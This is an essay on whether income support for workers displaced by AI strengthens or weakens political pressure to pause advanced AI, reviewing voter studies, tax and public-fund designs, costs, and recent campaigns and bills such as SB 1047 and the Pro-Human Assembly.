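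People who lose work to machines often blame someone else. In the United States, people whose jobs are at greater risk of automation tend to be more hostile to immigration and free trade, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Misattributed blame?*, which summarizes research by the political scientist Nicole Wu. A later experiment in Wu's *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023) found that Americans threatened by automation turned to policies against outsiders that they thought would protect jobs and wages. Most Americans in the surveys she examined liked technology, even though they worried about losing jobs to it.

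This anger can change elections. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) reports an estimate that exposure to automation makes people 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party, from a baseline of 4.8%. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, found that the radical right generally sides with mainstream conservatives in promoting AI, while the radical left most clearly favors restricting it. Desperate voters might therefore elect a leader who blames foreigners, promises to win the AI race, and has no interest in a treaty.

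Most of this evidence is about industrial robots and dates from before AI agents were common. Graduates who lose office jobs to a chatbot may find it easier to see what replaced them than factory workers did. Even so, it is risky to leave people desperate and hope that they blame AI companies.

### The case that security makes limits easier

Income support might instead strengthen the pressure to limit AI. An electrician who has lost his job may support a pause on AI development in principle but oppose it in practice, because he could find work building a data center and needs the wages. With a secure income, he could turn the job down, or at least vote for the pause without risking his home. A basic income would also give people more time for meetings and protests, much as retirement gives pensioners time for politics.

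A pause would also need a capable government. Officials would have to inspect data centers, track advanced chips and negotiate with China, probably for years. This would be very difficult for a government that was struggling to contain riots or might fall within months. Sterri and Skjelbred's own warning about authoritarian backlash supports this.

Income support would not restore the bargaining power people had when employers needed them, but it might keep them from giving up their remaining influence out of desperation. However, comfortable people often leave politics to others. Financial security plausibly gives people more freedom to demand limits on AI but less motivation to do so, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone which effect is stronger.

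### Compensation for lost trade

Governments have faced a similar choice over imports, between protecting workers with tariffs and compensating those who lose their jobs. In 1976, American shoe manufacturers asked President Gerald Ford for trade barriers. The U.S. International Trade Commission unanimously found that imports had seriously hurt the industry, and five of its six members recommended some form of protection. Ford refused, and instead offered workers up to two years of cash benefits, training, and help finding or moving to new jobs. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) uses this case to introduce the choice.

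Kim and Pelc studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports. They compared counties that had suffered similar damage from trade and found fewer calls for protection from imports where workers had successfully applied to the program. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs. This suggests that compensation can weaken the demand for limits, which supports Sterri and Skjelbred's argument.

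In a commentary, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, called the result surprising. It argues that if the program was meant to win support for trade, it has failed. The result and the institute's argument could both be right, since the program might have reduced requests for tariffs in some counties without making the country as a whole friendlier to trade. In the United States, producers and unions formally request many of these tariffs, so fewer requests do not necessarily mean that voters have changed their minds.

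*How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, an earlier paper by the same political scientists (Kim and Pelc 2020), examined twenty years of applications to the program. According to a summary by PoliSciData, places where the program responded less to job losses swung more toward Donald Trump in 2016. Trump had promised tariffs, so neglected workers may have voted for limits on what they blamed for their losses. This is the best support in this research for the claim that hardship produces demands for limits. But those workers could vote for a candidate who was already promising tariffs, while no major party has offered voters an international ban on advanced AI.

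AI also differs from trade in what limits can achieve. A tariff and a benefit payment both address lost income, so a steelworker who has one needs the other less. A limit on AI can also address the risk of extinction, and income support does not make people less afraid of an AI takeover. Income support would therefore probably weaken demand for limits meant to protect jobs much more than demand for limits meant to prevent extinction. That would hurt Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, which relies on worries about jobs, more than it would hurt campaigns that persuade people AI itself is dangerous.

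### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska's payments come from the industry that people might want to restrict. The state puts part of its oil revenue into an investment fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Alaskans strongly defend the dividend. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to let the government spend some of the fund's earnings.

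It is much less clear that the dividend has made Alaskans more willing to accept drilling. In 2020 about 58% of the state's voters rejected higher taxes on its largest oil fields, which fits the idea that people protect an industry that pays them. But oil also provides many of their jobs and much of the state's revenue, and oil companies campaigned hard against the tax. Because nearly all residents receive the dividend, researchers cannot easily compare recipients with similar Alaskans who do not receive it.

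The dividend also gives Alaskans only a weak reason to want more drilling. It comes from investments that the state has built up over decades, so it would continue for years even if new drilling stopped. By contrast, if the government paid a basic income out of each year's AI revenue, a pause could soon reduce the payments. Alaska's experience may suggest that campaigners who want both income support and a pause should avoid tying the payments closely to the industry's growth.

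### Whether threatened workers want payments or limits

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, surveyed about 6,000 Americans in 2018 on how the government should respond to layoffs. Most participants read a news story about a clothing factory that was closing. The cause differed between versions of the story and included new technology, bad management and foreign competition. A control group read about changes at the factory that cost no jobs. Participants could ask the government to do nothing, to help the workers financially or to restrict imports.

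Financial help was much more popular than import limits to begin with, but the layoff stories raised support for it by 10% at most, while they raised support for import limits by 20% to 200%. Support for import limits rose even when technology had caused the layoffs, although import limits would not have addressed that cause. Di Tella and Rodrik did not offer limits on technology as an option, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred them.

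Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, did offer that option. In autumn 2020 they showed 3,154 Americans an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Participants then rated their agreement with higher unemployment benefits, limits on imports and limits on automation, each from 0 to 100. The table shows the average share of a participant's total agreement that went to each policy.

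| Cause of the layoffs | Unemployment benefits | Limits on imports | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation by American firms | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Automation by foreign firms | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Moving jobs abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

People gave the most weight to benefits and the least to limits on automation, whatever had caused the layoffs. When the technology was foreign, about two percentage points shifted from benefits to limits on automation, a small but statistically significant change. Chaudoin and Mangini attribute this to economic nationalism, arguing that people hesitate to restrict an industry their own country leads. If that is true of AI, Americans may be among the people least willing to limit it, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

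The experiment does not show that paying people benefits makes them stop wanting limits. The shares add up to 100%, so when one rises, the others must fall in total, even if support for them has not changed.

Spanish workers reacted differently. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that most of those surveyed thought new technology was good for their workplace, and few wanted to slow it down. But the minority who were worried about it tended to want governments to slow it down, and showed little sign of wanting more compensation. An experiment that prompted people to think about technology at work had similar results. This helps Sterri and Skjelbred's case, since it suggests that fear of technology can lead people to demand limits. It also suggests that a payment might not satisfy them, which would leave less reason to withhold it.

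These studies did not involve generative AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested its effect on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though many rarely used them. Participants did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

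People who used ChatGPT were no more worried about losing their jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Yet they became more supportive of government help for workers, especially training. The effect on support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was weaker and less certain. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found AI useful expected to gain from it themselves but worried that others might lose.

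Using ChatGPT increased participants' support for helping workers and reduced their support for limits on AI, but none of them received income support. If the result still holds now that more than a billion people use AI, a growing number of voters may want to share its gains without slowing it down. But the participants used the chatbot for about half an hour in 2023, and had not lost a job to it or read about AI agents attacking another company.

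Politicians seldom propose compensation. In the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, it made up 2.3% of the responses politicians suggested to AI's effects on work, compared with 55.2% for promoting and investing in AI, 21.8% for regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% for training. The figure for restriction includes measures such as workplace rights and robot taxes, so it is a poor measure of support for a ban on more powerful AI. The few calls for compensation came almost entirely from the left, which also made the strongest calls for restriction. Promises of income support are too rare in these parliaments to explain why governments have not limited AI more.

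A basic income trial could test the question more directly. Researchers could give regular payments to randomly chosen people and ask everyone in the trial whether they supported limits on AI at work and a halt to training more capable models. They could also tell only some of the recipients that the money came from AI companies. If the payments reduced support for workplace limits but not for a halt to training, people who fear extinction would have little reason to oppose income support. If support for a halt fell only among recipients who knew that AI companies were paying, the problem would be the source of the money.

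## Which policies serve both aims and which set them against each other

Even if voters accept both income support and limits on AI, the limits may reduce the money available for income support. Brookings, a Washington research institute, sorts policies on AI and work into four kinds. Brakes slow automation, steers influence what employers and workers choose, buffers strengthen the safety net, and shifts change the role of paid work or who shares in AI's wealth. Most buffers and shifts leave AI development alone, so they can reduce extinction risk only indirectly, for example by preventing unrest. The table gives the likely effects of nine common proposals.

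| Policy | Existential risk | Livelihoods | Who pays | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Large reduction, if it holds | Delays job losses from better AI | AI companies, their investors and customers | Share prices crash, or development moves elsewhere |
| Licensing of advanced models | Reduction, if the tests work | Little effect | AI companies | Small competitors give up and prices rise |
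| Limits on data centers | Some reduction, if they are widespread | Slows automation but costs building jobs | AI companies, customers, towns that lose tax revenue | Companies build elsewhere |
| AI-use tax | Slight reduction, unless the tax is very high | Raises money and may slow replacement | AI companies and customers | The government comes to rely on AI |
| Public shares in AI companies | Reduction only if the government votes for safety | Modest payments that grow with AI | Existing shareholders | The government protects share prices |
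| Windfall clause | Slight reduction, if it eases rivalry between countries | Nothing until profits are enormous | Shareholders of companies that sign | It takes the place of taxes or limits |
| Basic income | No direct effect | A secure minimum for every adult | Depends on the tax | It uses up money for people in greater need |
| Wage insurance | No direct effect | Cushions a fall in pay | Taxpayers | Workers settle for worse jobs |
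| Reporting of AI layoffs | Slight, through better information | Earlier warning | Employers, a little | Employers mislabel layoffs |

### Pauses, licenses and data centers

A pause would do the most for both aims, if governments could enforce it, but it could also cause job losses. According to Prospect, seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. If a pause made their share prices fall sharply, people with savings in those companies would spend less, and firms unrelated to AI might lay off staff. A government planning a pause would have good reason to get emergency payments ready first.

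Licensing would let companies keep developing models but require them to get permission before releasing one, much as Amodei proposed in June. A model could pass all the safety tests he proposed and still replace a million clerks. A release license also comes too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company that built it.

Large companies can bear testing costs more easily than small ones. If small competitors gave up, the remaining companies could charge more, as in the worse path Rajan describes. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) offer a partial remedy, which is to tax the extra profit a company earns through market power. They argue that this tax does little economic damage because the company would have done the same work for less. However, this profit is hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that paid off.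 Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the paper.

Limits on data centers would reduce the computing power available both for training new models and for running the ones that replace workers. But each company would decide how to divide its share, and one afraid of falling behind might keep its chips for training and sell less to customers. That would protect some office jobs without making AI much safer. A cap on the computing power used to train any one model would address extinction risk more directly. Campaigners often oppose data centers for economic reasons too. The AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* warns against building an economy around one concentrated industry and calls for investment in industries that provide good jobs.

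### Taxing AI to raise money or to slow it down

A tax on AI use can raise money or slow AI down, but the best design for one purpose is poor for the other. To raise money with as little economic damage as possible, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that people buy for their own use, and exempt business use and AI development. They think a tax on computing power discourages investment, so governments should turn to it only if they cannot tax consumption enough. People who fear extinction may want to discourage that investment, and people who fear for their jobs may want to tax business use.

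The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would not apply when a company uses its own model to design the next one, which is the use that worries safety researchers most, because that use involves no sale.

Even a fairly high tax might not slow AI much. Suppose the price of having AI do a given task halves every year. A 20% tax would raise the price to what it was about three months earlier, and a 100% tax to what it was a year earlier. An employer about to replace its bookkeepers with AI would wait that long and then go ahead.

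A tax might do more by changing what companies build. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek and Stiglitz's finding that taxing technology that replaces workers can push developers toward tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax stops working once human labor has lost most of its value, so it would have to start early.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a much later economy in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. The government must decide how much to take for people each year and how much to leave to grow. In their basic model, the best share to take is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the share is 4%. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years and growth is fast, the share is about 11%.

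The model leaves out extinction. A simple way to add a 1% yearly risk is to multiply β by 0.99, since people have a 1% chance of not being alive to consume anything next year. The best share then rises from 4% to about 5%. People would take slightly more now because they might not be alive later, but this doesn't make the AI safer, so a tax chosen this way can't replace safety rules.

### Public shares in AI companies

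If the government owned shares in AI companies, it could pay people from the gains and vote on how the companies behave. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give three reasons to prefer share ownership to higher taxes on capital. A later Congress would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate, people might see the payments as earned income, and companies have less opportunity to avoid paying their owners than to avoid paying tax.

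Sanders has proposed the largest version, under which the government would take half the shares of the biggest AI companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% yearly payout would give everyone just over $1,000. Someone would have to decide which firms to include, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the range of possible AI companies as massive. The plan would also need a source of cash for the payout. The amount depends on the shares' market value, but the government would not have to sell any shares, and Prospect notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit.

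Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the government's directors could put public safety above profit, but the fund could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. This limit sensibly protects against price fixing, but it also hinders a joint slowdown, because no company wants to slow down while its rivals continue. The fund could try to stop one company from releasing a dangerous model, but Congress would probably need to pass another law to slow the whole industry.

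### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of world output, and each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit the company gives away |
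|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, made up of $24 billion on profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output and $464 billion on profit above 1%. World output is now over $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $100 billion.

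The promise is cheap to make before anyone knows which company will win. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a firm with a 1% chance of such profits in 2060 would face an expected cost of about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They accept that taxes might be better overall, but point out that a promise doesn't need a political majority and that the money could be shared internationally. Sharing it might also make countries less desperate to win the AI race, which is the most likely way for the clause to reduce extinction risk.

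The clause would not slow AI. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the rates so that a company always gains from earning more. They also hope the payments would reduce public pressure for "drastic responses" to the new economy, but Sterri and Skjelbred would welcome one such response, a ban on more capable AI. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might evade the promise through accounting tricks or simply break it.

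### Wage insurance and layoff reports

Until 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. The insurance paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. Someone whose annual pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that eligibility raised employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic adds that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

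This kind of help neither speeds up nor slows down AI development much. It also depends on employers having jobs to offer, so it works better when AI shifts people between jobs than when it replaces most workers. Anthropic expects to drop some measures of this sort if disruption becomes extreme, because they tie people's income to employment when society might need to loosen that link.

Layoff reports could serve both aims cheaply. Gene Sperling, who led the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, supports quarterly company reports on where AI displaces workers, a plan he details in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Anthropic accepts reporting duties for AI companies as well as employers. Companies could blame AI for layoffs to impress investors, or blame weak sales to avoid criticism, so measuring how much they use AI, as Anthropic suggests, may be more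 reliable than asking why they laid people off.

The same law could also require AI companies to report how much of their own research AI does. Safety officials need that figure to know how quickly the next models might arrive, and labor officials could use it to plan for job losses. The requirement would cost little and would not set back either aim.

### What a basic income would cost

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, based on the Census Bureau's estimate of about 267 million adults in 2024. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a more generous version, paying every person $15,000 a year, would cost over $5 trillion. That nearly equals all current federal spending apart from defense and interest.

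AI companies do not yet earn nearly this much. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on that November. If the government took all of it, each adult would get about $255 a year, or $21 a month. Paying the full $1,000 a month would take the entire revenue of 47 companies that size, including the money they need for staff and electricity.

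A more realistic 20% tax on AI revenue would need $16 trillion of revenue a year, about half the size of the US economy. An investment fund that paid out 5% a year would have to be worth $64 trillion, nine times the estimate for Sanders's fund. Broader taxes come much closer:

| What the government taxes | Rough size per year | Extra tax needed to raise $3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $12 trillion | 27% |
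| All consumer spending | $21 trillion | 15% |

The figure for wages is from Prospect, for 2024. The figure for consumer spending assumes that it makes up 70% of a $30 trillion economy. Both rates assume that nobody works or spends less because of the tax and that the government exempts nothing, so the real rates would be higher. A tax on wages is also a poor way to prepare for AI that replaces workers, since it would raise less as more people needed the money.

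The net cost to the public would be lower than $3.2 trillion. A lawyer who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off, although both sums appear in the budget. The government could also replace existing benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that this would move money toward childless, working-age people without disabilities and away from many who need it more.

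A full basic income is too expensive to fund from AI's gains now, and might become affordable only if AI became powerful enough to transform the economy. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, output is 35% higher after 30 years, and all the gains go to capital owners already in the richest fifth of the population. Scaled to today's economy, those gains would be about $10.5 trillion a year. A basic income would take about 30% of that, roughly twice what Dynan and colleagues assume current taxes would collect.

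Even then, $1,000 a month would not replace most salaries. The couple who lost $75,000 a year after tax would receive $24,000 between them. Sperling would spend less money on fewer people. He calculates that the government could fund or subsidize 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, in work such as elder care, school counseling and helping former prisoners find employment. By his estimate, it could also pay child allowances and wage bonuses, give 50 million people wage insurance or training, and still spend about $1 trillion less than some basic income proposals.

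Public jobs also have an advantage for people who worry about gradual disempowerment. A care worker on the public payroll can strike, and families would notice at once, while someone who only receives a payment has nothing to withhold. That leverage would last only as long as people preferred human care to machines. Dynan and colleagues expect that many people will prefer human care because so much of it is physical and emotional.

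### Who would pay under the main proposals

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests taxes on automated labor and a public wealth fund that AI companies would partly fund (The Next Web, 2026). It also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings (The Decoder). OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory". Their cost would therefore fall mainly on investors, AI companies and employers that automate.

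Anthropic proposes that the government pay for wage insurance. It says US evidence suggests the program could cover its own cost, because people who return to work sooner claim less in unemployment benefits and pay more tax. It suggests funding its proposed investment accounts partly with shares in AI companies. If unemployment rises above historical peaks, it lists capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible funding sources, but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them. Amodei, however, has suggested capital gains taxes as one way to fund a basic income.

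Sperling wants AI developers, and employers that cut jobs while benefiting from AI, to fund a five-year program for displaced workers. In the longer run he would help people however they lost their jobs, because he sees no reason to help someone who loses a job to AI but not someone who loses one to a bankruptcy. According to AI Directory's summary of his Financial Times column, he also proposes a tax credit for companies that retrain workers instead of laying them off, with a tax on AI use as one way to pay for it.

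Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax what people buy. Everyone who spends would pay, including retired and unemployed people, unless the government exempted basic purchases or gave the money back. But the revenue would depend much less on the success of a few AI companies.

### Why a government might want AI to keep growing

The current tax system gives the US government a financial reason to protect wages. Sperling cites research that found the US taxes labor at about 26% and software and equipment at about 5%. At those rates, if $100 billion a year moved from workers' pay to the owners of the software that replaced them, the government would lose about $21 billion a year. A higher tax on AI would recover that money, but it would also remove the government's financial reason to protect wages. If the tax on AI were higher than the tax on labor, the government would collect more revenue each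 time software replaced a worker.

Public ownership creates a similar problem. Prospect reports that Altman has proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a public fund and suggested that other AI companies do the same. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its contribution would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each adult about $9. Prospect argues that Altman might consider this a bargain if it made the government reluctant to regulate his company. It points to Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its progress on the environment.

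After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government held shares in banks that it also regulated. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter essay by scenarica, notes that the government deliberately made these shares temporary and largely non-voting, because permanent ownership compromises a regulator. The essay argues that the conflict between the two roles did limited harm with banks because owners and regulators both want a bank to stay solvent. With AI, the most profitable model may also be the most dangerous, so an owner and a regulator could want opposite things.

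Suppose Sanders's fund exists and pays everyone $1,000 a year. Congress then passes a pause, and shares in AI companies fall by half. The next payment is about $500, so a family of four loses $2,000 a year. Voters would notice the loss immediately, but nobody could identify the jobs the pause had saved or the catastrophe it had prevented.

The conflict is less severe than this example suggests if people are paid from a tax on current revenue instead of from the value of shares. During a pause, companies could keep selling their existing models and would save what they now spend on training new ones. Revenue might stay fairly steady, while share prices, which depend on expected growth, would fall sharply.

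The timing of a pause also matters:

| Situation | Money from AI | Need for income support |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads quickly | High | High |
| AI progress stalls by itself, early | Low | Low |
| Governments pause AI before many people lose jobs | Low | Low |
| Governments pause AI after many people lose jobs | Stops growing | High |

Korinek and Lockwood describe public shares in AI companies as a kind of insurance because they pay well if AI transforms the economy and little if it doesn't. The insurance works in the first two situations and does little harm in the third. It fails in the last, where displaced workers would still need an income but the government would have just stopped the growth it was counting on.

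In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues that AI can pay for a mass employment program. He also sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the AI that the ban allows can bring in enough revenue to fund the program without superintelligence.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

Paying for income support from general taxation would help, because a pause would then reduce one part of a large budget instead of the whole source of people's payments. The government would still have a financial interest in AI, with or without a special tax on it. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, federal debt in 30 years would be 136% of yearly output instead of 175%.

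Payments that depend on unemployment reduce the conflict further, because they also cost far less. In a workforce of 170 million, 10% unemployment means 17 million people. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $204 billion a year, about a sixteenth of the cost of a basic income. Paying them $3,000 a month would cost $612 billion. If a pause kept unemployment at 5%, these costs would halve, so the government would need less money during a period when AI was bringing in less revenue.

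The official unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic would also track the size of the labor force, the number of workers who want more hours, earnings, and labor's share of national income. It warns that existing rules for automatically extending unemployment benefits can take effect late and unevenly, and it wants a single trigger for all states. If unemployment lasted for years, Anthropic would gradually move everyone from payments based on their old salary to the same basic payment.

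A public fund could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in thousands of other companies, as Norway has done with its oil money. A pause would then cut people's payments less. The fund would lose its votes in AI companies as it sold, but the government could keep a "golden share". This gives its holder a veto over certain decisions without a claim on profits, so the officials who decided whether to stop a model would have no dividend to lose.

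The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests taxes and payments that adjust automatically to job displacement, labor's share of income or unusually high profits. A government could use such a rule to save money in years when AI companies did very well. A reserve of $408 billion would pay 17 million unemployed people $1,000 a month for two years, even if AI brought in no revenue during that time. Congress would have to resist spending the reserve early, and the temptation would be strongest in good years, when a pause seemed least likely.

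## What happened when campaigns and bills joined the two

Congress has passed none of these designs, but campaigners and legislators have tried several times to unite people who fear extinction with people who fear for their jobs. Their attempts roughly test two predictions. Warnings of extinction should have pushed aside help for workers if the distraction argument is right, while job loss should have become the main issue in campaigns that began over extinction if Leicht is right.

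### Actors and a safety bill in California

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model helped cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill included no protections for jobs or pay.

Fear of catastrophe motivated the bill, but groups with economic concerns also supported it. One of its sponsors was the California branch of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

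Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Twelve days earlier he had signed two bills restricting the use of digital copies of living and dead performers, which SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members. The actors' support for SB 1047 had not kept their own bills from becoming law, but it was not enough to prevent the veto.

The results were reversed in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from letting software alone decide whom to fire. Over the two years, each concern had one bill signed and one vetoed, and there is no sign that either side's bill displaced the other's. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

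### A summit without the unions

In Britain the two concerns competed more openly. In November 2023 the government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of British unions, helped organize an open letter in which more than 100 groups and individuals complained that the summit favored big technology companies and shut out the workers AI was already affecting. Only about 100 people could attend, so inviting one guest could mean leaving out another.

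At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI's dangers, and Britain set up a public institute to test advanced models. The following April, the TUC published a draft law on AI in hiring and firing, which the government did not adopt. The unions lost access to the summit, but the government might not have adopted their draft law even if there had been no summit.

### A construction halt with conditions for workers

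In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that relied on both concerns. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met three conditions:

- **Safety.** The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
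- **Livelihoods.** Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public gets a share of the wealth that AI companies generate.
- **Local effects.** New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, need local consent and create union jobs.

The bill opens with ten warnings from business leaders and scientists. Six are at least partly about machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's is about extinction alone. But the conditions for ending the halt cover both concerns, so a law that dealt with only one would not meet them.

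This changes the usual risk of bundling, because anyone who blocked the sharing of AI's wealth would also prolong the construction halt. AI companies would therefore have a reason to lobby for income support. But Congress would have to pass the halt first, and a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions.

The halt is incomplete protection against extinction, because companies could keep training better models in their existing data centers. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which addresses the worry that companies would build abroad instead.

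### Unions and the pause

Leaders of several large unions later joined Sanders at a conference to oppose the industry's plans. Wilkins reports in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* that they renewed his call for a pause in AI development until there were safety nets for the workers it might displace. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said workers had to get their fair share of the profits.

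These leaders came to the conference because of jobs. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers came closest to talking about loss of control when she said humans should be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot."

The unions' condition should worry people who fear extinction, though. A pause that depended only on safety nets would help workers, but a government could repair its unemployment insurance, extend benefits and then lift the pause, even if nobody knew how to control the next generation of models. Sanders's construction bill guards against this by also requiring a safety law.

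### Thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, came to the alliance already worried about losing control of AI and wanting more allies. Participants at a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans drafted 33 principles, which the institute published that March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists labor unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organizations among the supporters.

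The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) begins by describing a "race to replace" people, in which AI first replaces creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then takes over most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. This account is close to the theory of gradual disempowerment, and it lets a union member and someone who fears extinction sign the same text without agreeing on which danger is worse.

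The principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's agency and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Principles this broad are easy to support. More than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed for the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. However, the institute was promoting its own declaration, and people who like a principle may still oppose a tax or a pause that would put it into practice.

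### Extinction warnings and the Pro-Human Assembly

In September 2026, extinction risk from AI became a leading political issue for a few weeks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) describes alarm in both parties. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up".

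On September 15 the Future of Life Institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Its speakers included Sanders, Casar, Shuler, Weingarten and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended.

Sanders raised both concerns in his speech. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work, and he compared its development to racing toward a cliff. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

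*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of a few technology "oligarchs", but Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI and chips before turning to rules at home. He also wanted Trump to act by executive order, because he thought Congress would take too long.

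The most visible disagreement at the assembly was about China, and nobody had to choose between preventing job loss and preventing extinction. That is mildly encouraging for the coalition, although speaking together requires far less agreement than backing a joint bill. A treaty would also need the kind of cooperation with Beijing that Bannon rejects.

Some people on the left thought the alliance involved too much compromise. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of giving political legitimacy to the far right. It objected especially to Amy Kremer, whose earlier group had organized the January 6, 2021 rally for Trump in Washington. It also noted that the Future of Life Institute, whose speakers denounced oligarchs, had received $10 million from Elon Musk and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a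 founder of the Ethereum network.

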